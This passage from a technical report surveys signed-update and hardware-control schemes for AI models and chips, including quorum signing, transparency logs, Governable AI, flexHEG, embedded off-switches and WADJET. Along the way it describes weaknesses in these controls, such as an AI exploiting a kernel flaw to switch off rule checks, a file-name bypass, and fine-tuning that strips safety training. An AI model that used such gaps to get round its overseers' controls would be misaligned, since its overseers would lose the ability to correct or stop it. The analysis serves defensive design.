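To enforce this division, the gate has to store which key can change each protected object. If it accepts any of the manufacturer's keys for any object, an attacker who steals a settings key can use it to install new weights.

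Keys can also have different lifetimes. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF that expired on 2 October 2026, uses three levels of keys. A root key stays in an HSM for years, each model family has a signing key that lasts for months, and the keys that sign a model's answers last for days or weeks. Someone who stole the root key could still forge everything below it.

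Dividing the keys between the policy team and the model team means each can sign a sound file without anyone having tested the two together. CrowdStrike's crash and GPT-4o's flattery both came from combinations of parts that had seemed fine separately. The manifest should therefore list only combinations of versions that the signers have tested.

### Three signatures out of five

Quorum signing makes an update valid only if at least M of N keyholders have signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for controls on AI chips, includes sample code for the check. The device computes the update's digest and goes through the signatures. It skips unknown signers and signers it has already counted, verifies the rest, and accepts the update once it has M valid signatures.

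Skipping repeated signers stops a thief with one key from submitting the same signature three times. But the code counts signers' names rather than their keys, so the manufacturer must also make sure no public key is listed under two names.

Suppose the robot manufacturer gives keys to five people and requires three signatures. Any three of them can approve an update, so two can be on holiday without delaying a release. A thief would have to steal three keys to forge an approval, but could then sign any update, including one that replaces the list of keyholders and locks the manufacturer out.

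If two keys are lost in a 3-of-5 scheme, the remaining three keyholders can still approve updates, but only if they all agree. If a third key is lost, nobody can approve anything, including replacement keys. In general, an attacker needs M stolen keys to forge an update in an M-of-N scheme, and all updates are blocked once N − M + 1 keys are lost.

| Rule | Stolen keys needed to forge | Lost keys needed to block |
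|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If each key had a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing control of a 3-of-5 system would be:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

That is far better than the 5% risk with a single key, but thefts are rarely independent. If all five people keep their keys in the same model of HSM or approve updates with the same software, one flaw could expose every key. A stolen key that has been revoked also counts as lost until someone replaces it. With two keys already lost, revoking a third would block all updates, so the manufacturer should replace each key as soon as it is lost.

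The number of signatures required can depend on the change. *Technical Options* suggests requiring a large majority for an update to the whole system and a smaller one for a change that keeps a parameter within a set range. The robot might need one signature to adjust its speed within the approved range, three for a new policy file and four to change the keyholders.

A quorum helps against theft and against a lone insider, such as the employee who changed Grok's prompt. It helps much less if every signer relies on the same faulty evidence. Five people at CrowdStrike who looked only at the validation program's result would all have approved the July file. A quorum is more useful when its signers judge an update in different ways. If one of OpenAI's expert testers had held a required key, that tester might have blocked the launch, but might also have signed. Each extra signer adds review work,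 so the manufacturer should save large quorums for changes that need them.

### Public logs of signatures

A transparency log is a public list of signed records whose operator can add entries but cannot secretly alter or remove old ones. The log keeps its entries in a hash tree, so changing an old entry produces a root digest that doesn't match the one observers saved.

The robot could refuse any update that arrives without proof of its place in the log. A thief with three keys could still forge an update, but would have to publish its digest, and the manufacturer could notice an entry it had not made. This works only if someone watches the log and the robot can learn of the theft in time. Observers also have to compare root digests, in case a dishonest log operator shows the robot one version of the log and the public another. The log needs only the policy file's digest, so the file can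 stay private.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the idea to a public agency that uses a language model to assess grant applications. When the agency adopts a policy, it signs and logs a manifest containing digests of the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software. An independent verifier compares the manifest with an attestation from the machine that will do the scoring. The agency cannot later claim it approved a different configuration.

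Commercial AI services currently offer outsiders much less. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and programming interfaces of nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven published numerical safety results. Five documented a model name that customers could tie to a fixed version, and two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders enough information to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving it to newer models.

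One researcher scored the companies and a second checked the evidence. They used only public information, and the companies may keep better records internally. A log combined with attestation could close much of this gap, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cautions that attestation gives no protection against a provider who controls the whole attestation system. An outside party has to verify the hardware's identity and keep the expected digests.

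### Staged release

CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of machines first and checks for problems before sending them to larger groups. The robot manufacturer could run an update on 10 robots for a day, then on 100 for three days, then on all 1,000. A gate can enforce these stages if the first manifest lists only 10 device numbers and each later stage needs a new signature.

Staged rollout works best for faults that are frequent and obvious. CrowdStrike's faulty rule crashed a computer the next time Windows reported a certain kind of event, so releasing it to a small group first would probably have revealed the problem quickly. Suppose a new policy file causes one dangerous movement per 1,000 robot-days. Testing it on ten robots for one day would have a 1% chance of revealing the fault, and testing it on 100 robots for three days would have a 26% chance.

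Staging can also miss some harms because they look like success. OpenAI tried its update on a small number of users first, but it measured what they liked, and many people like flattery. And staging delays good updates, so most of the 1,000 robots would wait four days for an urgent security fix.

### Test results tied to a digest

Testers can sign a statement that weights with a given digest achieved a given score on a given test. A gate could then require both this statement and the manufacturer's signature, and reject weights that nobody had tested.

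Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for cases where the developer will not reveal the weights and the auditor will not reveal the test questions:

1. A TEE starts from a published software image and proves this with an attestation.
2. The developer sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test.
3. The TEE computes the digests of both, runs the test and signs a record that links the digests to the score. It publishes the record in a transparency log.
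4. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE checks that the loaded weights match the record. It returns each answer with an attestation that includes the score.

The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the CPU of an Amazon cloud computer. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without this protection. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a TEE that includes a GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

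To fit the model into the TEE, the researchers compressed its weights to four bits each. The compressed model answered 51.4% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the 16-bit version on the GPU answered 58.9% correctly. They attribute the gap to the compression and a difference in how much text each version could process at once. Their design lets a developer prove that the compressed model came from the full one and then use the compressed model's score as an approximation for both. A strict gate should reject that substitution, because the two models have different digests and may behave differently.

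The common signing formats do not yet support such a gate well. Sharif's proposal includes signed records for training data, weights, compression and deployment, but none for test results. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group at OpenSSF, said in a podcast that version 2 of the OMS format, which the group had not yet released, should hold statements about test scores alongside the model's signature. One proposed layout gives each statement its own line, and Maruseac noted that somebody could delete a line. A gate should therefore keep its own list of required tests and reject a model if any result is missing.

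### Why a result does not carry over to the next version

Fine-tuning gives a tested model a new digest, which shows that the weights have changed but not how much or in what way. A large change to the weights may hardly affect the model's behaviour, while a small one can remove its safeguards.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the attack does not require having the weights. Gomes also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough.

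Many fine-tuned models keep most of the original's behaviour, so the old result is some evidence about the new version and can help testers decide where to look first. But for a large language model, nobody can calculate from the old score how far the new version might depart from it, so the manufacturer has to test the version with the new digest.

The same weights can also behave differently with another system prompt or filter threshold. CrowdStrike's testing had a similar gap. Microsoft's certification programme covered each release of the Falcon program with the channel files current at the time, but CrowdStrike kept sending new channel files afterwards. A signed test result for the robot should therefore list the digests of its weights, policy file and settings together. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for disclosure or new tests of a deployed system: a change in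 what the system can do, a measurable shift in its behaviour, and the replacement of a component.

### Manufacturer's keys or owner's keys

The remaining dispute is about who should be able to approve changes. If only the manufacturer can sign, the warehouse company cannot raise the robot's speed limit to meet a deadline, and neither can an intruder on its network. This benefits the company's workers, who bear the risk of a collision and usually have no say in the settings. The manufacturer also knows the robot's braking distance and test history better than most owners do.

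Letting only the manufacturer sign updates is risky because the manufacturer can be wrong, slow or out of business. If a signed policy file sends robots into a busy corridor, the owner may have to switch them off until the manufacturer responds. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt and its keys disappear, nobody can fix a security flaw. Independent repairers cannot install a corrected part, and researchers cannot test a modified version. Sole control over signing also lets a manufacturer charge high prices for repairs or withdraw features the owner has paid for.

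If only the manufacturer held the signing keys for an AI model, customers could not adapt its weights. Gomes argues that countries without large data centres depend on downloading models and adjusting them to local languages and institutions. He accepts that the same freedom lets people remove safeguards.

If the owner holds the signing key instead of the manufacturer, the owner can repair the robot, correct the manufacturer's mistakes and keep the robot working for years after support ends. But the owner can also loosen the safety limits, and so can anyone who steals the key. A small warehouse company is probably worse at protecting a key than a manufacturer with offline computers and five keyholders.

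The manufacturer can share some powers with the owner. Like the emergency key, an owner's key could tighten limits but not loosen them. It could also postpone an update, as CrowdStrike's customers can now do. For deeper changes, the robot could accept the owner's signature only after someone turns a switch on the machine. Its attestation reports would then show insurers and safety inspectors that it runs modified software. The manufacturer could also leave a set of keys with a trustee, who would release them if the company stopped supporting the robot. Someone would still have to decide which limits an owner can never loosen.

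### Regulators and states as co-signers

A regulator whose signature was required for every update could stop a manufacturer from releasing one that endangers the public. It would need enough technical staff to examine each update, and someone on call so that urgent fixes didn't have to wait. It would need fewer staff if it signed only the permitted ranges and the list of required tests, and left individual updates to the manufacturer.

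*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips whose rules several states set together. In the basic version of this scheme, each major state or group of states holds a key, and a new rule needs all their signatures. This prevents a majority from, for example, slowing down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. But the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant state accepts, and the states may agree too slowly to keep up with the technology.

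A state might avoid a stricter rule by not installing it, so each set of rules expires after, say, three months, and any chip that hasn't installed a new set locks itself. But then a single state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next set. A state would be especially tempted to do this if it had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips.

The proposed remedy is to let a majority extend the current rules. But a group of states could then publicly agree to a stricter rule while secretly signing an extension of the old one for a hidden data centre. Signing devices that number every signature and block conflicting ones might prevent this, but the paper leaves the details to later research.

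The alternative is to require only M of N votes. A state could then block a change alone only if it held at least N − M + 1 votes. (The paper gives N − M, but withholding N − M votes still leaves the M needed.) Powerful states would probably insist on a veto.

States might be more willing to accept losing votes if the chips limited future rules, for example by rejecting any rule that makes a chip report its user's data to the authorities. David Dalrymple's original concept included such limits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that key parts of his concept are probably infeasible at first, for technical and political reasons.

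### What the law requires

Current law does not require regulators to countersign updates. The three sets of rules below call for manufacturers to protect their updates and seek new approval for certain changes.

UN Regulation 156 has been in force since January 2021 and covers road and farm vehicles with updatable software in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates well enough to reasonably prevent tampering and invalid updates, but the regulation does not require digital signatures or any other particular method. Manufacturers also need a certificate for their update management system, which lasts up to three years.

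Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the update affects any approved system. If it changes the vehicle's approved characteristics, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority, which can ask for more tests. For wireless updates, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if installation fails. This requirement would not cover an update that installs correctly and then behaves badly, as GPT-4o's did.

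**US rules for medical devices** let a manufacturer get approval for changes in advance. Congress created this route, the predetermined change control plan, in December 2022. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

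A manufacturer can then retrain its model within the plan without applying again. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This resembles the pre-approved ranges described earlier, but the FDA also approves the testing method, which makes the approach workable for weights. In separate cybersecurity guidance, the FDA recommends that devices verify signatures or MACs on software and its version numbers. Neither guidance document is binding, but the law requires makers of connected devices to show reasonable assurance that the devices are secure.

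The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance, or if it changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Systems that keep learning can change without a new assessment if the provider described those changes in advance. Anyone other than the provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. This could include an owner who uses their own key to install new weights.

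The act also requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, but it does not require signed updates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies such a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Gomes objects that the most dangerous modifications fall far below any such threshold. Qi and colleagues' ten examples, for instance, would use far less than a third.

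## Which designs for AI systems exist, and what have they shown?

Researchers have adapted signed updates for AI in several ways. Governable AI comes closest to protecting the warehouse robot's policy file, because it puts signed safety rules on a separate computer that checks the model's commands. Other designs control what AI chips may compute or whether they may run.

### Governable AI: signed rules outside the model

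*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the AI on one device and connecting the sensors and motors to another, called the controller. Every command to the motors has to go through the controller. The controller's main program, the rule-enforcement module, checks each command against a file of rules and the machine's current state. The module passes on permitted commands. If a command is forbidden, the module either replaces it with a safe alternative, which can be to do nothing, or returns an error so that the AI can try again.

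The main example is a self-driving car. Under one rule, if the AI requests a steering angle above the maximum for the car's speed, the module should use the maximum instead. The robot's speed limit works the same way, but a rule file can cover many such limits and change without new firmware.

The module has an interpreter, which translates rules from near-ordinary language into formal ones, and an engine that applies the formal rules. Traffic specialists could therefore write rules for cars without help from programmers. The formal rules cannot use recursion or probabilities, so that engineers can test every path through them. But if the interpreter mistranslates a sentence, the car will enforce a rule nobody approved, so reviewers should also test the translation.

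The rules and the module each have their own signing terminal. Both terminals stay offline, and their owners switch them on only to sign. To change the robot's rules, the manufacturer would go through ten steps:

1. A signer plugs a USB key containing a cryptographic chip into the rules terminal.
2. The signer starts the signing program and selects the new rule file.
3. The program computes the file's digest.
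4. The program sends the digest to the chip in the USB key.
5. The chip signs the digest with a private key that never leaves it.
6. The program collects the signature.
7. Someone copies the rules and the signature to the robot, by any route.
8. The rule-enforcement module computes the digest of the file it has received.
9. The module checks the signature with its built-in public key.
10. If the signature matches the digest, the module loads the rules.

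Wang and colleagues also allow quorum signing. The chip signs whatever digest it receives, so the signers depend on the terminal to show them the right file. The terminal has no network connection, but it must read a file prepared on another computer, so an attacker could reach it through that file.

The module checks a version number before it accepts an update. The design does not specify where the controller stores the current number. A manufacturer should keep it in protected memory to prevent rollback.

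### What the prototype showed

Wang and colleagues tested the module on small simulated maps, not on a vehicle. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had to plan a route across a grid with some impassable squares. The researchers generated ten random maps of each size and tested them ten times.

| Map | Success without the module | Success with the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
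| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

The module had a record of which squares were roads. When the model selected a forbidden square, the module rejected the move, returned an explanation and let the model retry until it selected a legal one. The check itself blocked every illegal move, but the higher success rate also reflects the explanations and extra attempts, which the model did not get when it worked alone. A fairer comparison would have given the model the same explanations and extra attempts without enforcing the rules.

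In separate tests, the researchers altered the module's program file and the rule file. Linux did not run the program or open the rule file, because neither matched its signature. The researchers also ran a program named "malicious_ai" on the controller, and it failed to open the file through which software sends commands to the motors.

The sample code for this last protection is weak because it identifies the motor device by its file name, "secure_ctrl", and lets only the rule-enforcement module open a file with that name. On Linux, an administrator can normally create a file with a different name that leads to the same device, and the sample code would not block access through it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless claim that the protection works even against administrators.

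These tests show that existing tools can carry out the basic checks. The researchers reported no timings and no attempts by outside experts to break the system.

### How much of the safety does the proof establish?

Wang and colleagues claim provable safety against an AI with the worst intentions and complete knowledge of the system, including every flaw in its code. Let c be the AI's command, s the machine's state and r the loaded rules. The module calculates:

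output = rectify(c, r, s)

The proof uses the signature on the module to show that the controller has loaded the program its developers signed. It uses the signature on the rules in the same way to show that r is a particular rule set, q. It then applies this assumption:

for every c and s, rectify(c, q, s) is an acceptable command

The output is therefore always acceptable, but most of that safety comes from assuming that the rules already prevent every unacceptable command. If the robot's signers forget to forbid the loading dock, the controller can verify every signature and still let the robot drive in. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the rules are adequate, and argue that the rules only need to cover current and near-future risks because people can update them later.

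The proof also assumes that the module's code does exactly what its designers intended. They recommend testing and formal verification, and suggest existing rule engines such as Drools and Prolog, but these are large, general-purpose systems that are hard to verify completely. Prolog also allows recursion, which the design forbids in its rules.

The threat model excludes physical attacks, so the proof does not apply to a thief who opens the robot and connects the motors to another computer. It also does not cover false sensor readings, such as the false navigation signals described earlier.

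**The cryptographic assumptions** are stronger than what real cryptography guarantees. The proof assumes that two different files never have the same digest. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests and far more possible inputs, so some files must share one. Its security depends on how much computing it takes to find two such files.

Wang and colleagues imagine 8 billion people, each with a 128-core processor that tests one key per core in every clock cycle. They calculate that these processors would need about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years to find a 256-bit key. Finding two files with the same SHA-256 digest takes only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which the same processors could make in 3.5 billion years. That is still far too long for a practical attack, but nobody has proved that a very intelligent AI could not discover a faster method.

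The proof also treats checking a signature as the reverse of signing, so that the check returns the original digest. This is true of RSA in its simplest form, but with Ed25519 and ECDSA, which the design also lists, the check only returns whether the signature is valid. The standard repair for both problems is to assume that forging a signature or finding a collision would take an impractical amount of computing. The conclusion would then hold except with negligible probability.

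**The operating system** is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues use a TPM and signature checks to ensure that the controller starts genuine Linux software, and conclude that this blocks attacks on the operating system. But genuine software can contain flaws that an attacker can exploit after it starts. The AI in their threat model knows all these flaws and can send any message to the controller. If one message triggers a flaw in the Linux kernel, the AI can switch off the rule checks or command the motors directly, even though every file on the controller still has a valid signature.

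### What survives the objections

If the loader works and the keys are safe, an attacker who alters the rule file in storage or on its way to the controller can't get the altered file loaded without a valid signature. Because the rules and the module that enforces them have separate keys, someone who steals the rules key can't replace the module's code.

The main advantage is that engineers don't have to understand the model. They have to verify a small program with simple inputs instead of 14 GB of weights. If the controller is sound, the sensor readings are correct and the rules cover the danger, the check will block any command that would cause it.

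A manufacturer could make these conditions more realistic by replacing Linux with a much smaller system, such as the formally verified kernel seL4, and accepting commands only in a short, fixed format. The robot's commands could consist of a speed and a direction, which would leave an attacker few ways to exploit the program that reads them.

### A secure processor beside every AI chip

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo calling for research, proposes a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor would run compliance firmware, which checks whether a computation follows rules that several parties have agreed on. A protective casing would permanently disable the chip if it detected tampering.

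The rules could limit the size of a training run, require safety tests during training or allow a model's weights to run only on approved devices. To enforce them, the processor needs reliable information about what the chip is doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends placing the processor on the path that data and instructions take to the chip, possibly by modifying the network card.

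Suppose a rule limits the total number of calculations behind a model. Chip A does 2,000 calculations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own calculations twice. The proposed firmware instead sends a list of how many calculations each chip has done, so A adds 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B and gets the correct total of 3,000.

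The device would accept new compliance firmware only with a quorum of signatures. To stop owners from refusing stricter rules, *Technical Options* adds temporary licences that state the oldest version allowed to run. If the firmware is too old or the licence expires, the chip stops.

For the data-centre model, flexHEG could prevent an unapproved training run. It would not ensure that the finished model follows its system prompt unless someone wrote a compliance check that could detect violations, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably.

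The goal in the memo was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. *Technical Options* mentions one prototype, which measures power use. Such measurements can help identify what a chip is doing, but they do not test whether a device rejects unsigned rules.

*Technical Options* lists work on the parts of a version based on the network card that adds up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining them. It estimates that deployment could take two to four years if integration is easy. If chipmakers have to build the processor into new chips, those chips could take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in leading AI development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classifies flexHEG's verification of computing claims as needing research and development.

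### Off-switches inside the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each one controls something the chip needs, such as a switch that directs data to the left or right. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip does not work.
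2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, and the chip's owner sends it to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs the nonce and returns the signature as a licence.
4. The block checks the licence with a public key built into its circuitry, and adds to its allowance if the signature is valid.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

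A licence works only once because the block uses a new nonce to request the next one. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), an earlier paper by Petrie, puts the licence check in the chip's firmware. Chipmakers could introduce this design sooner, but an attacker would need to attack fewer places to defeat it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a milder form of licensing, in which the chip may slow down instead of stopping when its licence runs out.

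Petrie also suggests adding some blocks that use no cryptography, in case someone breaks the algorithms. Each would share 10,000 secret bits with the authority and request 50 of them for every licence. After five years, an attacker might have seen half the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the other 25 bits in a request would take about a year at one guess a second. But some requests contain more known bits than others, so an attacker who made one guess for each new request would succeed about once in (4/3)⁵⁰, or 1.8 million, attempts, which would take three weeks at the same rate. The designer would need more secret bits or longer delays.

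Petrie reports no prototype, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also lists hardware off-switches as needing research and development.

### Permission to run and approval of what runs

A licence authorises a chip to operate but does not authenticate its configuration. If an intruder replaced the data-centre model's weights, the chips would request licences as usual and run the altered model. To reject the new weights, the system would need a write gate or a loader that checks their digest.

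When no new message arrives, a robot with a write gate keeps its old speed limit, but a chip that needs a licence stops. This makes an off-switch useful against stolen chips, even if whoever has them keeps them offline. However, a failure at the licensing authority could also stop every chip, and if the authority lost all copies of its private key, the chips would never restart. A robot's brakes should therefore not depend on a chip that needs a licence.

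*Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, argues that whoever holds the licensing key is the governing authority, and suggests that the holder be a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholder representatives. Petrie mentions that future licences could apply only to particular weights, which would combine permission to run with a check of what the chip runs.

### A gate that approves every job

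*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) builds and tests a gate that approves individual jobs. The gate sits between the main processor and an AI accelerator on a small programmable chip. Each job consists of 12 instructions telling the accelerator where to find its input and weights, where to write the result, how large the matrices are and when to start.

A separate board encrypts an approved job and adds a sequence number and a MAC. The gate receives the whole job, checks the MAC and requires a higher sequence number than the last one it accepted. It records the new number before sending any instruction to the accelerator.

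If a system checked each instruction separately, software could combine the first part of one approved job with the rest of another, and every instruction would still have a valid MAC. In a simulation of 11,000 such mixtures, this kind of system started 8,000 jobs that nobody had approved. The whole-job check stopped them all. A manifest prevents the same problem by listing the files that belong together.

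El-Hadedy tested the gate with calculations from a 30-layer language model, which needs 210 jobs for each pass. The gate accepted all 21,000 approved jobs and rejected all 14,700 altered or reused ones. After each rejection, it accepted a new approved job.

A formal proof of the gate's circuit description showed that the gate sends no instruction unless the cipher circuit reports a valid MAC. The proof holds for all possible inputs and any behaviour of the cipher circuit. The evidence that the cipher circuit computes the cipher correctly comes from NIST's test cases and the hardware experiments. El-Hadedy then put 12 faults into the circuit description, one at a time, and the proof failed each time, as it should. These results are stronger evidence than the proof for Governable AI, which assumes that the software is correct.

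The gate added about 10 microseconds to each job, or 2.1 milliseconds to a full pass of the model. These figures exclude the time the other board needs to approve and send each job, which El-Hadedy did not measure. A slow connection could add far more delay than the gate.

The gate fixes the address of the weights but not their contents, so an intruder could change the weights in memory without affecting the job's MAC. The design also requires that untrusted software cannot reset or reprogram the chip. The prototype lacked the restrictions needed to ensure this, so an intruder with full control of the main processor might be able to remove the gate.

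### Deployed systems

The security features in current processors can already support simpler controls. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration with the company Mithril Security, in which one organisation lends a model to another it does not fully trust. The model runs in a TEE on an Intel processor. The lender can measure the model's use and switch it off, and the borrower can't read the weights. The institute cautions that the demonstration may not be ready for deployment because of its speed and known attacks on the hardware. Switching off the model also doesn't stop the borrower from running a different one on the same computer.

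Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, uses similar protections in a commercial service that handles requests needing a larger AI model than an iPhone can run. According to Apple's security team, the servers run only code that Apple has signed, and Apple publishes the digest of each software release in a transparency log. The iPhone checks a server's attestation before sending a request, and encrypts the request so that only servers running a published release can read it. An insider who started a server with unpublished software would therefore receive no readable requests.

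Apple designed this system to keep users' data private. A published release can still contain a model that gives harmful answers. Apple alone decides what to sign, but outside researchers can inspect the releases, which makes it harder for Apple to change the software secretly. An operator would have to include a system prompt or filter threshold in the signed and published release to give it the same protection.

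iPhones also refuse unsigned changes to their operating system. Before installing an update, the phone sends Apple its unique chip number, the digests of the new software and a nonce, and Apple's server signs a response that covers all of them. Once Apple stops signing an old release, nobody can reinstall it with a recorded approval, because the phone generates a new nonce each time. This is similar to the exchange in Petrie's off-switch, except that Apple approves particular software instead of a period of use. It requires an online signing server, which the robot manufacturer could avoid by using signed release numbers and a monotonic counter.

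Carmakers can protect a driving model by putting its weights inside a signed firmware image. If the car downloads the weights or settings separately, each file needs its own check.

### Comparison of the designs

| Design | Protected object | Verifier | Keyholder | Maturity | Tested evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governable AI | Safety rules and the program that enforces them | Software on a separate controller with a TPM | Rule-makers and developers, with separate keys | Laboratory prototype | Small simulated maps and a few tampering tests |
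| flexHEG | Compliance firmware for AI chips | Secure processor beside the chip | Several parties, possibly states | Proposal, with one prototype that measures power | No published test of signed rule updates in the sources described here |
| Embedded off-switch | Permission to operate | Thousands of circuits inside the chip | Regulator or group of states | Paper design | Calculations of size and resistance to attack |
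| WADJET | Individual accelerator jobs | Gate on a programmable chip | Separate approval board | Working prototype | 21,000 approved jobs released, 14,700 attacks blocked, and a formal proof |
| Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security | Weights and terms of use of a leased model | TEE on an Intel processor | Organisation lending the model | Demonstration from 2023 | Working demonstration with published code |
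| Private Cloud Compute | Server software | Apple's server hardware and the user's device | Apple | Commercial service | Public software releases that researchers can inspect |
| iPhone updates | Operating system | Start-up code and security hardware in the phone | Apple | Widely used | Long use in consumer devices |
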